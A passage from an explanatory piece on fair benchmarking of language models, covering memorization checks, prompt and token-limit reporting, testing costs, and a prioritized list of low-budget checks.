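**Had either model seen the questions?** Given the first 60% of each older problem, A reproduces the rest word for word on 31% of them and B on 4%. On the 150 problems published after both models were trained, A averages 70.5% with the four new prompts and B averages 71.0%, a difference too small to rank them. A's lead disappears on these problems, which neither model could have memorized.

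Even a solid lead would have applied only to competition mathematics. A claim about reasoning in general would need tests on several kinds of problem. If the company had claimed that A gains more from reasoning, readers would also have needed to know which direct-answer baseline it used.

The company can still say that A scored 2.6 points higher with its chosen prompt and a generous token limit, but not that A reasons better than B. The reader hasn't shown that the models are equally good either, and would need many more new problems to detect a difference of a point or two.

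### When only a few checks are affordable

Thorough testing is expensive. One run of both models on 500 problems takes 1,000 replies, while testing 12 prompts with ten runs each takes 120,000. At 8,000 tokens per reply and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the cost rises from $80 to $9,600. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that without grants for model access, a few well-funded groups could dominate the evaluation of the strongest models. A rule that every paper must test a dozen prompts could increase that risk.

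Reporting the prompt, effort setting and token limit takes much less work than running the test, so the extra work is a poor excuse for omitting them. Publishing which questions each model got right also takes almost no work, and it lets readers make the paired comparison themselves. If the questions have to stay secret, results listed by question number are enough.

With little money for extra runs, it makes sense to do these checks in order:

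1. Count the replies that reached the token limit and read about 30 of the wrong ones. This needs no new replies, and scoring and cut-off errors have caused some of the largest false differences in this field.
2. Rerun only the cut-off replies with a higher limit, for every model in the comparison.
3. Spread a single run over several prompts. Give each question one of five prompts at random, using the same one for both models. This costs no more than using one prompt throughout and makes the average depend less on any one author, though it leaves too few questions per prompt to rank the prompts.
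4. Test a small set of new problems if the benchmark is old enough for the models to have seen it in training.

An evaluator with money left over should first try other prompts and openings on a base model, or other effort settings and token limits on a current reasoning model. If the benchmark has only a few dozen questions, the evaluator should then repeat the runs. Equal training should come last because it costs the most.

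A short list of checks can be enough to choose between two products, but not to declare a model safe. If an evaluator could afford only a few attempts to elicit a dangerous ability and they all failed, the evaluator should report the failures and what the attempts cost, and leave open whether a better-funded attempt would succeed.
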